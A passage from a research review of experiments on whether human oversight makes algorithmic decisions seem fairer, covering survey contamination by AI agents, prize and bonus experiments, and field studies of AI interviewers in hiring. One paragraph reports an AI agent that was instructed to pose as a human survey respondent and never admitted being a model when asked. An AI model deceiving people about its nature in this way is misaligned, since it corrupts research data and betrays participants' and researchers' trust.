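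Evidence on AI agents that complete whole surveys is contradictory. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests to tell agents from people and used them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag people at the same rate online as in person, about 4% to 40% of the online participants were agents.

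Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, led a study that found far fewer AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the work of traditional scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human participants on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents or chatbot help did.

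Prolific funded this study and made the detector. In a pilot, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. A detector that catches ordinary agents might also miss one designed to avoid detection. Xu and Malkin found that agents from commercial providers often identified themselves as AI and refused to take surveys meant for people. Westwood's agent, which was told to pose as a person, never said it was a model when asked directly.

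Most researchers use weaker methods. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed participants using language models, 64% had relied on an AI-like writing style and only 11% had used detection software. Writing style can't be checked when participants only give a rating from 1 to 7, but researchers can add an open question and record keystrokes, as Xu and Malkin recommend. When Xu and Malkin asked participants for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected chatbot users described it as a sphere or spherical, whereas most other people answered "round" or "circle". *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found that models can do many of the standard paid tasks cheaply, so paying people for correct answers does not guarantee human effort either.

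Chatbot use by participants cannot account for the older findings about human oversight, because Wang and colleagues recruited their participants in early 2019, and the papers by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach and by Kern and colleagues came out in 2022. Chatbots could more easily have affected the 2025 holiday-rental experiment, because participants had to explain their ratings in writing before they rated fairness.

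The formula above shows how much contamination would matter in a new study. Suppose the loan study finds an effect of 0.5 points, models write 8% of the answers, and the effect among those answers is 1.5 points. The effect among people is then (0.5 − 0.08 × 1.5) / 0.92, or about 0.41 points. Model-written answers could account for the whole effect only if they made up a third of the total. That is implausible on a platform with a contamination rate of a few per cent, but the share on Mechanical Turk may well be more than a third.

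### Onlookers and decision subjects

Even attentive participants have usually not faced the kind of decision they are asked to judge. Eleven of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed concerned criminal justice, most prominently software that assesses defendants before trial. Few crowdworkers have waited in jail while a judge considered its assessment of them. Most have probably never applied for asylum or depended on a benefit that an agency might stop.

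People affected by a decision may know things that others have to imagine, such as whether the office answers letters. Someone whose appeal failed may expect little from a human reviewer, while someone whose caseworker corrected a mistake may value human review more than any crowdworker would. Being affected by the decisions could therefore make the oversight effect larger or smaller.

Research on related questions suggests that how a decision affects people sometimes influences their views. Lee and colleagues (2017, 2019) interviewed people about an algorithm that distributes donated food among non-profit organisations. According to Starke and colleagues, preferences for equality, equity or efficiency varied both between and within the groups that the algorithm affected differently. Crowdworkers resemble people with real cases, however, in how the outcome influences their judgements of fairness.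 Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who had won considered court officials fairer, much as the crowdworkers who had passed considered the algorithm fairer. The survey is weaker evidence that the outcome caused the difference, because courts do not decide cases at random.

The holiday-rental study comes closest to comparing affected people with crowdworkers on oversight. Whether civil servants were involved mattered both to the hosts interviewed and to the crowdworkers in the experiment. But the groups seemed to differ on details: many hosts also cared about the exact rule behind a decision, while the type of AI model had no clear effect of its own on the crowdworkers. Hosts may care more about such details because they would have to contest the decision. The difference could also come from the method, because interviewers ask people to think aloud about every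 feature of a system, which may make every feature seem important.

Reweighting cannot solve this problem, because the sample contains too few affected people. If 2% of the 800 readers had been refused a loan in the past year, that would be 16 people, or eight for each version, and the 95% confidence interval for their oversight effect would extend about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. The researcher would have to recruit refused applicants separately, for example through debt advice services, give them the same two texts as the crowdworkers, and compare the oversight effects in the two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points would again take about 1,900 people, half of them refused applicants.

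### When crowdworkers are the decision subjects

One argument for using crowdworker samples is that algorithms also manage crowdworkers. On Mechanical Turk, statistical models analyse workers' performance to decide who receives the Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Amazon does not tell workers exactly how this is decided. Wang and colleagues chose this qualification for their experiment because participants would have a personal interest in it. Participants who believed the story thought they were learning about a decision on their own work.

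The researchers varied six features at once: the result (pass or fail), the role of staff, whether the organisation published information about the algorithm, who had built it, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether its error rates were similar for all demographic groups. In the biased version, for example, the algorithm made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women. The features combine in 96 ways, with about six participants for each combination. The design still works because the researchers compared everyone who read about staff review, roughly half the sample, with everyone who did not, and random assignment balanced the other features between the two groups.

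In Wang's study, the gain from staff review was close to zero. Features of how the organisation had built and used the algorithm, including staff review, together explained less than 1% of the differences in fairness ratings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's onlookers, however, responded clearly to high human involvement. Wang's participants were judging decisions about themselves, but they also knew their result and read a much vaguer description of what the staff did, so we can't conclude from this comparison that people care less about oversight when the decision is about them.

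Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out in the average. In the comments, one participant wanted "some human oversight to increase its fairness". Another considered the process somewhat fair because there was no Amazon employee who could make a mistake. If both views were common, review would have raised some ratings and lowered others. The researchers suggest that people without expertise may not know how such features affect an algorithm.

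They also acknowledge that participants may not have believed the description, which would weaken any effect of the staff's role. Other scenarios, they add, such as hiring, school admissions or predicting reoffending, might have produced very different results. The questions, which the researchers adapted from earlier studies, were another weakness, because some asked whether the process was fair to "job-seekers" or would lead to "great hiring decisions", wording that poorly fits a qualification for existing workers.

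Wang and colleagues describe Mechanical Turk workers as representative of the ordinary people whom the algorithm affects. That is reasonable for an algorithm that grants a Mechanical Turk qualification, but it does not make the workers representative of people whose benefits or bail depend on one. A worker who fails to qualify misses some better-paid tasks but can continue with the others, while a claimant who loses a benefit may have no other income and no other agency to apply to.

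## Comparing with experiments that affect participants' pay

Researchers can let a person or an algorithm decide which participants get a bonus, but they cannot stop a claimant's benefit to see how the claimant reacts. In these real-consequence experiments, participants may lose money by avoiding a procedure they dislike. Most of the experiments compare an algorithm with a person who works without one, so they provide evidence on claim (a), that people consider full automation less fair than a human decision, but not on claim (b), that adding a person to an algorithm helps. A 2026 experiment tests both claims, using people's choices instead of fairness ratings.

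### Applying for a £16 prize

In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) recruited 1,191 people in the UK through Prolific. Participants added two-digit numbers under a time limit, then wrote a short job application in which they described their motivation and strategy and guessed how many sums they had solved.

The researchers grouped each participant with three others. Participants who applied for the "job" would receive £16 if their application ranked first in the group and nothing otherwise, while those who did not apply would receive £4. The ranking covered all four applications, including those of participants who chose not to apply, so nobody had to guess how many rivals would enter. Someone who cares only about average winnings should apply if their chance of ranking first is above 4/16, or 25%, which is also the average chance in a group of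 four.

Participants made this choice four times, in random order, for four ways of ranking the applications:

- Human only. Another Prolific participant, in the role of employer, scores the applications.
- Human decides with AI advice. ChatGPT scores the applications, and the employer sees its scores before deciding on the final ones.
- AI decides with human advice. The employer scores the applications, and ChatGPT sees those scores before deciding on the final ones.
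- AI only. ChatGPT scores the applications alone.

There is human oversight when a person makes the decision with AI advice. An employer who only advises ChatGPT does not oversee it, because they cannot approve or reverse the result.

| Who ranks the applications | Men who applied | Women who applied | Total who applied (of 1,191) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 33.1% | 33.4% | 396 |
| Human decides with AI advice | 32.4% | 31.0% | 378 |
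| AI decides with human advice | 31.0% | 29.8% | 362 |
| AI only | 30.0% | 28.8% | 350 |

Compared with when a human decided alone, the application rate for men and women together was 1.5 percentage points lower when the human decided with AI advice, 2.8 points lower when the AI decided with human advice, and 3.9 points lower when the AI decided alone. Each estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points. The 3.9-point drop is clearly significant and means about 12% fewer applicants, which supports claim (a).

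Measuring the oversight effect requires comparing a human who decides with AI advice to the AI alone. Irlenbusch and colleagues did not test this difference, because they compared every other arrangement with the human-only one. Their estimates imply an effect of 3.9 − 1.5 = 2.4 points, so giving a human the final say removed about 60% of the drop. Since every participant made all four choices, the standard error of this difference should also be about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 4.6. In a direct test, the effect would therefore probably have been statistically significant, but only barely. The 60% figure is much less certain because it is the ratio of two imprecise estimates, and its interval runs from about 10% to more than 100%.

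The drop of 1.5 points under oversight was not statistically significant (p = 0.175), and its confidence interval runs from a drop of 3.7 points to a gain of 0.7. The data are therefore compatible with the possibility that giving a human the final say fully restores people's willingness to apply, and also with almost no restoration. To show full restoration, researchers would have to decide in advance which difference is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. With a limit of one percentage point, they would need about 12,000 participants for an 80% chance of success, even if the true difference were zero. Because the data are compatible with full restoration, the experiment also does not support the paper's conclusion that human involvement fails to eliminate the reluctance, at least where a human makes the final decision.

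The choice of baseline also affects the gender result. Compared with human only, a human final say left men's application rate almost unchanged but lowered women's by 2.4 points. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of human involvement varies by gender. Compared with AI only, however, oversight had almost the same effect on both groups, raising the application rate by 2.5 points for men and 2.2 points for women.

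The paper's other main finding is that the reluctance comes mostly from people who had avoided competing for pay in an earlier task. AI-only ranking significantly reduced applications among these 785 people but not among the 406 who had chosen to compete. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears, because the second group is smaller and the two groups' reactions to AI-only ranking did not differ significantly.

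### Who decides last

The experiment also tests claim (c), that the gain depends on who has the final say, more cleanly than the vignette studies did. In both mixed arrangements, the employer and ChatGPT each read and score every application, and the only difference is who goes last and makes the decision.

Participants were 1.3 points more likely to apply when the human decided. The standard error is again about 1.1 points, so the interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 3.5. According to Irlenbusch and colleagues, Newman and colleagues (2020) suggest that a partnership between human and AI seems fairer only if the human remains the default decision-maker. The difference is in the same direction but too uncertain to confirm this. Human advice that ChatGPT could ignore raised applications by 1.1 points compared with AI only, which could also be due to chance.

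### What an application measures

If people's answers exaggerate their dislike of algorithms, an experiment with money at stake should find larger gaps in fairness ratings than in choices. Irlenbusch and colleagues do not report fairness ratings, and the published wording of their questionnaire includes no question about fairness. The questions cover objectivity, gender stereotypes, trust and how much a rejection would hurt.

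The best substitute is the score that participants expected, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average across all participants was 6.9 from a human alone, 6.6 from a human with AI advice, 6.4 from ChatGPT with human advice and 6.2 from ChatGPT alone. The drop from 6.9 to 6.2 is about a third of a standard deviation, whereas the 3.9-point drop in applications is less than a tenth. Human oversight recovered about 60% of each drop.

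This does not mean the expectations were exaggerated. The prize depended on rank, so a participant could expect ChatGPT to mark everyone harshly and still apply. Participants also reported their expectations after making their choices, and may have adjusted those expectations to fit the choices.

A yes-or-no choice can also miss a preference that a rating would reveal. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of winning will probably apply even if they dislike ChatGPT, and someone who expects a 5% chance will probably stay out whoever decides. A mild dislike changes only the choices of people close to the break-even point. The size of the oversight effect is therefore hard to compare with those from vignettes. It was about 0.05 standard deviations here and 0.36 for high human involvement in the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. Part of that difference may come from the real money, but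 part comes from measuring a choice instead of a rating.

The decision to apply does not show whether a participant considers ChatGPT fair either. Someone who considers it unfair may still apply because they expect to benefit, and others may not apply because they misjudge their chances. On average, women who had avoided competition expected 5.9 from ChatGPT and received 6.2, while men who had chosen to compete expected 6.8 and received 4.7.

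Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to the bank in the loan example:

- The human was a stranger recruited online, not a professional with experience of such decisions. A loan officer might reassure applicants more.
- Every participant saw all four arrangements, so it was obvious that the evaluator was the feature under study. As in Nagtegaal's experiment, seeing several options may also have changed people's preferences. Real applicants usually see one procedure. The researchers adjusted for the order of the choices but did not report each participant's first choice separately.
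- The computer paid each participant for only one randomly selected part of the experiment. If every draw gave equal chances, each application decision had a 1 in 16 chance of counting. The safe £4 was then worth 25 pence on average, and a winning application was worth £1.

### A researcher or an algorithm as judge

Dong and colleagues put a smaller sum at stake. They paid 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to complete a 100-item personality test. The workers knew in advance that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a positive verdict would earn them a $1.30 bonus. The next day, 363 returned to learn the verdict and rate its fairness. Dong and colleagues had reversed the verdict for half of them, but later explained this and paid the bonus to everyone who had earned it.

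About 64% of the workers took the test seriously, whether an algorithm or a researcher was judging. Fairness ratings depended on the verdict but not significantly on who gave it. Among those who took it seriously, Bayes factors favoured no difference between algorithm and researcher in reactions to unfair treatment, by about 18 to 1 for procedural fairness and 16 to 1 for distributive fairness.

These results are evidence against a large gap, but not against a gap of the usual size. With 363 people, the margin of error for a difference in fairness is about 0.2 standard deviations either way, which is larger than the gap of 0.16 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found between an official and an algorithm. A Bayes factor does not remove this problem, because it compares "no difference" with a particular alternative. If that alternative allows for large differences, the Bayes factor can favour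 "no difference" even when a small difference exists.

The experiment is also relevant to claim (e), that the outcome matters more than who decides. The verdict clearly had the larger effect. But serious workers who were denied the bonus had also been misjudged, so their ratings could reflect disappointment about money, anger at the mistake, or both.

Dong and colleagues also surveyed 488 people in the UK, of whom 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. People who expected an AI manager to leave them no way to appeal were less willing to accept one (the correlation was −0.43). The experiment does not establish that such objections disappear once people deal with a real algorithm for real money, because the survey asked about management in general, while the experiment concerned a single verdict on a questionnaire. The experiment also had no oversight condition, and nobody could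 ask the researcher to check the algorithm's verdict, so it provides no evidence about whether an appeal would have mattered to the workers.

### People who choose the algorithm and prefer the human's decision

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), participants chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. The researchers recruited 362 people from the subject pool of a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Most earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, while a few served as the human decision-makers. In each of six rounds, two earners saw each other's tokens and each chose a decision-maker. If they disagreed, the computer picked one of the two choices at random. One round counted for payment, and the average participant earned €9.10.

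Participants chose the algorithm in about 64% of cases. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer it because they feared human favouritism. To test this, they told everyone in some sessions which of two paintings the others preferred, a standard way to create rival groups in a laboratory. This made no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm.

The way the two options were described may also explain the result. Participants read that the algorithm would determine a fair distribution from a survey of several hundred people, while the alternative was a single anonymous participant. Some may have chosen the algorithm because they trusted several hundred people's views of fairness more than one person's. The options were not what Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalent, so the result does not show that people prefer algorithms as such.

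After seeing the decisions, participants were slightly more satisfied with those made by humans. The difference was 0.17 points on a seven-point scale across all sessions, and 0.25 points in comparisons of ratings by the same person. The result for fairness is less clear. Human decisions scored 0.12 points higher across all sessions, which was not statistically significant, and 0.24 points higher in the same-person comparisons, which was significant only at the 10% level.

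Both differences are small compared with the effects of the decision itself. Losing tokens lowered the fairness rating by about 0.7 points. Inconsistent decisions, such as redistributing what someone had earned through effort but not what they had won by luck, lowered it by 1.4 points. The algorithm made such decisions in 12% of cases and humans in 5%. The analysis accounts for this difference, which therefore does not explain the remaining preference for human decisions. These results support claim (e) for the outcome and show that consistency can matter even more.

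Choices and ratings therefore conflicted within one experiment. A bank that let applicants choose between an employee and a program might find that most choose the program and are then less satisfied with its decisions. Which result is relevant depends on whether the bank wants to predict what applicants will choose or how satisfied they will be afterwards.

Chugunova and Luhan also collected ratings before and after participants learned what the tokens were worth. Until then, participants knew only that each token would bring between one and six cents. Learning the value lowered the average fairness rating by 0.1 points but had no detectable effect on the gap between human and algorithm. Participants therefore did not need to know the exact sum to form a fairly stable judgement, but because the money was real throughout, this does not test hypothetical bias.

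In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2026), workers completed three tasks and then chose whether a participant in the role of manager or an algorithm would decide whether to hire them or another worker. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people are reluctant to let algorithms judge them. But workers chose the algorithm more often when they knew that it did not use their gender to predict performance. The experiment therefore supports claim (a), but it also shows that the preference for humans depends partly on what people know about the algorithm. As in *Ruled by robots*, participants could not choose a human who used the algorithm, so neither experiment tests oversight.

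### Effort when an AI judges the work

Two experiments published in 2026 measured how people work when they expect an AI to evaluate them. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 Americans recruited through Prolific volunteered to write a fundraising message for a food bank. The researchers told some participants that people would rate their message and others that an AI would. They also varied whether the rating affected pay. When it did, participants earned one cent per point, up to $1, and another $10 if their message was among the 20 best.

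This experiment varies both the pay and the evaluator, so it comes close to the four-group design that Fitzgerald's equation requires. The table shows how the AI group differed from the human group. Participants rated fairness from 0 to 10. Those with a human evaluator and no performance pay spent an average of 294 seconds writing.

| AI minus human evaluation | Without performance pay | With performance pay |
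|---|---|---|
| Rated fairness | −0.73 points | −0.63 points |
| Rated fairness, in standard deviations | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| Writing time | −7 seconds | −23 seconds |
| Writing time, in standard deviations | −0.04 | −0.14 |

Money hardly changed the fairness gap. The difference between −0.73 and −0.63 is 0.10 points, with a standard error of about 0.23, estimated from the group sizes. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.55, so the true effect of money could be large enough to remove most of the gap. Even the unpaid participants wrote a real message that an AI or a person rated, so this difference does not quite measure hypothetical bias in effects. It is the nearest estimate these experiments provide, and it concerns full automation rather than oversight.

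In this study, ratings show larger gaps than behaviour. The differences in rated fairness were clearly significant at the 5% level, but the overall differences in writing time were not. AI evaluation reduced effort mainly among people who gave less priority to food shortages, who wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less. People who cared more about the cause also considered the AI less fair, by about the same amount, but worked as long for it as for human raters, so their fairness ratings would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

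Fairness also does not seem to have been the main reason for the lower effort. Among the less committed participants, the belief that an AI was worse at recognising good messages could statistically account for about ten seconds of the 41-second reduction, and beliefs about fairness could account for less. Most of the reduction remained unexplained. The researchers did not randomise these beliefs, so the beliefs may not have caused the change in effort.

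A week later, participants learned whether their message had scored above or below the median. Those whom the AI had rated still considered its evaluation about 0.65 points less fair, and scoring above the median did not remove the difference. Real experience of an algorithm therefore does not always soften people's views, contrary to what Dong and colleagues' critique of vignettes might suggest. The tasks may explain why the two experiments' results differ, since checking whether someone filled in a questionnaire carelessly sounds more like a job for software than judging whether a message moves people does.

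Some unpaid participants read that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their message was. They believed this, since they were more likely to say that emotional language would earn a good rating, but they did not consider the evaluation fairer or work harder. Giving the AI human criteria apparently did not make up for the lack of a human evaluator. No group had a person checking the AI's ratings, so the results do not show whether that would be an adequate substitute.

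The study also shows that imagined and real behaviour can be hard to compare, because the share of people who say they would donate less is a different quantity from the average change in donations. The researchers asked a separate group, who rated the messages, how they would react to an organisation that used AI to identify effective ones. About 30% said they would be less likely to donate, and 3% said more likely. When the message writers could donate part of a real bonus, those whom an AI evaluated gave 4.5% to 6% less, which was not statistically significant. Abel and colleagues point out that donations would fall by 6% if 30% of people each gave 20% less.

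In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) offered more money. They paid 208 American crowdworkers $8 to write captions for 20 photographs, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Participants knew whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge their captions. Those judged by ChatGPT wrote more (251 characters on average, compared with 229), but their captions were worse than others of the same length. They also rated their happiness with a high score lower (4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for a high score from a human).

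This is weak evidence that people work less for an AI, because output rose even though quality at a given length fell. It suggests that people value a human's approval apart from the money, since both groups competed for the same number of bonuses. Almog and colleagues recommend that firms consider adding human review where quality matters most, but they did not test whether this would restore quality.

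Participants in the experiment also pasted text into 20% of their captions when ChatGPT was the judge and 10% when a human was, which suggests that more people in the ChatGPT group used chatbots or other outside help. The difference may come from only a few people, because 26 participants pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, and ten more such people in one group than in the other would be enough to produce it. But if the effect is real, the share of answers written by language models can also differ between versions of other studies of algorithms. Random assignment cannot prevent this, because the version itself causes the difference.

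### How much was at stake

| Study | Participants | Money that depended on the evaluation | Human oversight tested? | Relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | 1,191 UK crowdworkers | £16 or nothing, against a safe £4 | Yes | (a), (b), (c) |
| Dong and colleagues | 504 crowdworkers | $1.30 | No | (a), (e) |
| Chugunova and Luhan | 362 people from a German university's subject pool | Part of an average payment of €9.10 | No | (a), (e) |
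| Abel and colleagues | 1,491 US crowdworkers | Up to $1, plus $10 for the 20 best | No | (a) |
| Almog and colleagues | 208 US crowdworkers | Up to $20 | No | (a), through effort |

These sums are real but small, and no participant risked anything they had owned before the experiment. Most of the samples also have the limitations of crowdworker samples, and the German participants were 25 years old on average. None of the five studies compares different domains, so they provide no evidence on claim (d), that oversight matters more in some areas than in others.

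Larger payments would not make these choices better measures of fairness, because participants whose pay depends on the result have a reason to prefer whoever is likely to give them more. In *Ruled by robots*, people who had earned more than their partner through effort or skill were more likely to choose a human. They may have believed that a person would respect what they had earned, or they may just have hoped to keep it. A bank that wants to know whether customers consider its review fair still has to ask them, preferably after a decision that matters to them.

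Participants in the £16 experiment could also avoid ChatGPT and take £4 instead, whereas a benefit claimant usually has no such alternative. Reluctance that reduces applications in an experiment might therefore lead to complaints or appeals at a public agency, or have no visible effect because claimants have to accept the procedure.

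## Comparing with field studies of real applicants and other affected people

People who apply for a real job have more at stake than participants competing for £16, and the decision is about them, not someone else. In a field experiment, researchers randomise part of an activity that would take place anyway, such as hiring, which avoids these two weaknesses of vignettes. But most field experiments on AI in hiring address employers' questions, such as how many applicants drop out. To learn about human oversight from these experiments, we have to check what the researchers randomised, whether oversight differed between the groups, and what the applicants did.

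### AI interviewers and human decisions

The largest of these experiments took place in the Philippines, where a recruitment firm hires customer service staff for American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that the firm received about 70,000 applications in three months and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. A recruiter interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second, and applicants in the third could choose either. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to offer the applicant a job. The AI told applicants at the start of each call that it was not human and that a recruiter would make the decision.

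Few applicants objected strongly to the AI interviewer. In the AI group, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews failed for technical reasons. These figures come from transcripts, so they may miss applicants who never took the call. Of those who received a job offer, 93.6% accepted after a human interview and 92.1% after an AI interview. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a drop of about three percentage points to almost no change. AI interviews led to more offers (9.7% of applications, compared with 8.7%), and the additional recipients may have differed from the rest, so the acceptance rates are not perfectly comparable.

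Applicants in the two groups also rated their experience similarly. Their willingness to recommend the firm, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. They rated AI interviews as less natural than human ones but about equally fair (p = 0.68). Among those who answered a question on gender discrimination, 3% of about 1,800 people in the AI group and 6% of about 350 in the human group said they had felt it. If similar numbers rated fairness, the true difference between the groups' ratings is probably no larger than 0.14 standard deviations in either direction.

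Only 14% of the people the firm invited completed the survey, and those who had hung up on the AI may have been especially unlikely to do so. Applicants may also have given flattering answers because the firm could still hire them. To check this, the researchers randomly sent some invitations straight after the interview and others after the hiring decision, and found no significant difference in the answers. This makes flattery less of a concern, but it is surprising because most applicants did not get an offer, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues a bad result lowered fairness ratings by a full point. Perhaps few rejected applicants responded.

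This experiment cannot measure the effect of human oversight, because a human made the decision in all three groups. Applicants may have accepted the AI interviewer because they knew that a person would decide, or they may not have cared who decided. To find out which, the firm would have had to let the AI decide on some applications.

The experiment does offer a real-life version of another comparison from the vignette studies, between a human who decides with an algorithm's help and one who decides without it. The result from the Philippines is closer to that of Kern and colleagues, who found no preference between the two, than to that of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, who found that people preferred the assisted human. However, the AI in the Philippines collected information, whereas the algorithms in the vignettes recommended decisions.

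*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that the experiment covers only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

### Why most applicants chose the AI

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. This is surprising if people want to deal with a human, but several explanations have little to do with fairness.

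One reason applicants may have chosen the AI is convenience, since it could interview them at any time, including immediately after the invitation. Among applicants who applied online and eventually started a job, the average wait for an interview was 0.6 days with the AI and 1.9 days with a recruiter, though the medians were closer, at 0.3 and 0.5 days. This time was lost again after the interview, because recruiters took longer to decide on interviews they had not conducted themselves. The median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, so applicants who chose the AI to get a job sooner may have been disappointed.

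The way the firm asked may also have favoured the AI. Online applicants who did not choose in time received a call from the AI, which described the process and then asked whom they preferred. Someone already on the phone with the AI may have found it easiest to carry on. Of the online applicants who chose, 82% picked the AI. Other applicants came to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them to choose, and 69% picked the AI. Scheduling probably mattered less there, so convenience may not explain the whole preference. But applicants had chosen how to apply, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

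Liking AI also explains little of why people chose it. Among survey respondents who had been given the choice, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively.

Applicants may also have chosen whichever interviewer they thought would make them look better. Those who chose the AI scored lower on the language test (3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.37) and slightly lower on the analytical test. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up analysis by Jabarian and Reshidi that treats the choice as strategic, revealing how applicants see their own strengths. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the AI's popularity in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*: convenience, a more standardised interview, and perceived fairness or objectivity.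 The experiment does not separate these reasons, so the 78% shows what applicants choose under these conditions, not which interviewer they consider fairer.

In the choice group, about 22% of applicants chose a human interviewer, but only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to continue. If the groups were otherwise alike, most applicants who would have preferred a human put up with the AI when they had no choice. A low refusal rate after a bank or agency introduces automation therefore doesn't show that few people mind it.

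### Recorded interviews and a vignette that tested the same choice

Applicants were much less willing to do without a live interviewer in an American experiment led from Monash University. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned them to different next steps:

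| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm their interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview with a person on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview, with no interviewer present | 2,535 | 40% |

In a recorded interview, applicants read five questions on a website and recorded their answers. This requirement reduced the number of people who continued by more than half compared with clicking a link, but much of that drop could come from the effort of doing any interview. The comparison with the live interview is more informative, and it showed a gap of 28 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because only 94 people were in the live group, but the confidence interval of roughly 18 to 38 points excludes a small effect. Recorded interviews also deterred well-qualified applicants. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 41% completed a recorded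 interview and 77% completed a live one.

Who would evaluate the recording mattered far less. The researchers told about half of the recorded group that an AI would evaluate their answers and the rest that the hiring team would. Completion was three points lower with AI evaluation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17; confidence interval from a drop of about seven points to a gain of one). This is close to the 3.9-point drop in applications that Irlenbusch and colleagues found when ChatGPT alone awarded their prize. Both results concern claim (a), that people prefer a human decision to full automation. Neither the invitation nor the website offered a human check of the AI's evaluation, so this experiment does not test oversight.

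The result also shows that human involvement can mean very different things to an applicant. Applicants whom the hiring team would evaluate did not talk with that team, and most of them still dropped out. Review by an employee who never contacts the applicant may similarly do little for people who want a chance to explain themselves.

High drop-out does not always mean that applicants dislike AI. In *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants for real jobs completed the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. The median AI interview in the Philippines took less than ten. Without a group that had to complete an equally long interview with a person, we can't tell how many applicants dropped out because of the AI rather than the effort.

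To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues ran a vignette experiment with 606 crowdworkers who had relevant skills and said they would apply for the advertised jobs. Half imagined being invited to a live interview and half to a recorded one. Because the wording was based on the real invitations, the vignette responses can be compared unusually directly with real applicants' behaviour.

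How well the vignette matched real behavior depends on how its answers are interpreted. Participants rated their likelihood of completing the interview from 0 to 10, averaging 8.8 if it was live and 8.0 if it was recorded. Read as probabilities, these ratings imply completion rates of 88% and 80%, which are far too high and differ by less than a third of the real 28-point gap. The researchers instead counted only people who answered 9 or 10 as likely to complete the interview. This gives 69% and 47%, close to the real rates of 68% and 40%. (A footnote in the paper gives the real rates as 79% and 47%, which also leaves a gap of about 30 points.) But nothing in the scale makes 9 the right cutoff, so a researcher without real data for comparison could not have known which interpretation to trust.

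The direction of the effect was right under either reading. The vignette also suggested two reasons for the drop-out. Participants believed the employer had invited 35% of applicants to a recorded interview but only 21% to a live one, so they expected more competition. They also rated the recorded interview 1.2 points less fair on a scale from 0 to 10. They did not think it would take significantly more effort or lead to a worse-paid job.

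The evidence for the first reason is stronger because the researchers also randomised what participants were told about the share of applicants invited. Participants who learned that 75% had been invited said they were less willing to complete the interview than those who learned that 3% had (6.5 compared with 8.5). The researchers did not randomise beliefs about fairness, but each additional point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.38 points more willingness. The fairness gap could therefore account for about 0.46 of the 0.76-point difference between the two formats. However, people may also call an interview unfair because they do not want to do it.

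### Opposite reactions among women and men

People can react strongly even when the average effect is close to zero. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job and invited all 726 applicants to answer five interview questions in writing. In the invitation, they told applicants, at random, that either an AI or the hiring team would evaluate the answers, and they kept everything else the same.

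Overall, 58.3% completed the interview when they expected the hiring team to evaluate it and 52.5% when they expected an AI. This difference was not statistically significant. But women's completion rate rose by 18 points with the AI, from 52% to about 69%, while men's fell by 13 points, from 60% to about 48%. The average was negative mainly because three quarters of the applicants were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same reactions would have produced a small gain:

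(0.5 × 18) − (0.5 × 13) = 2.5 points.

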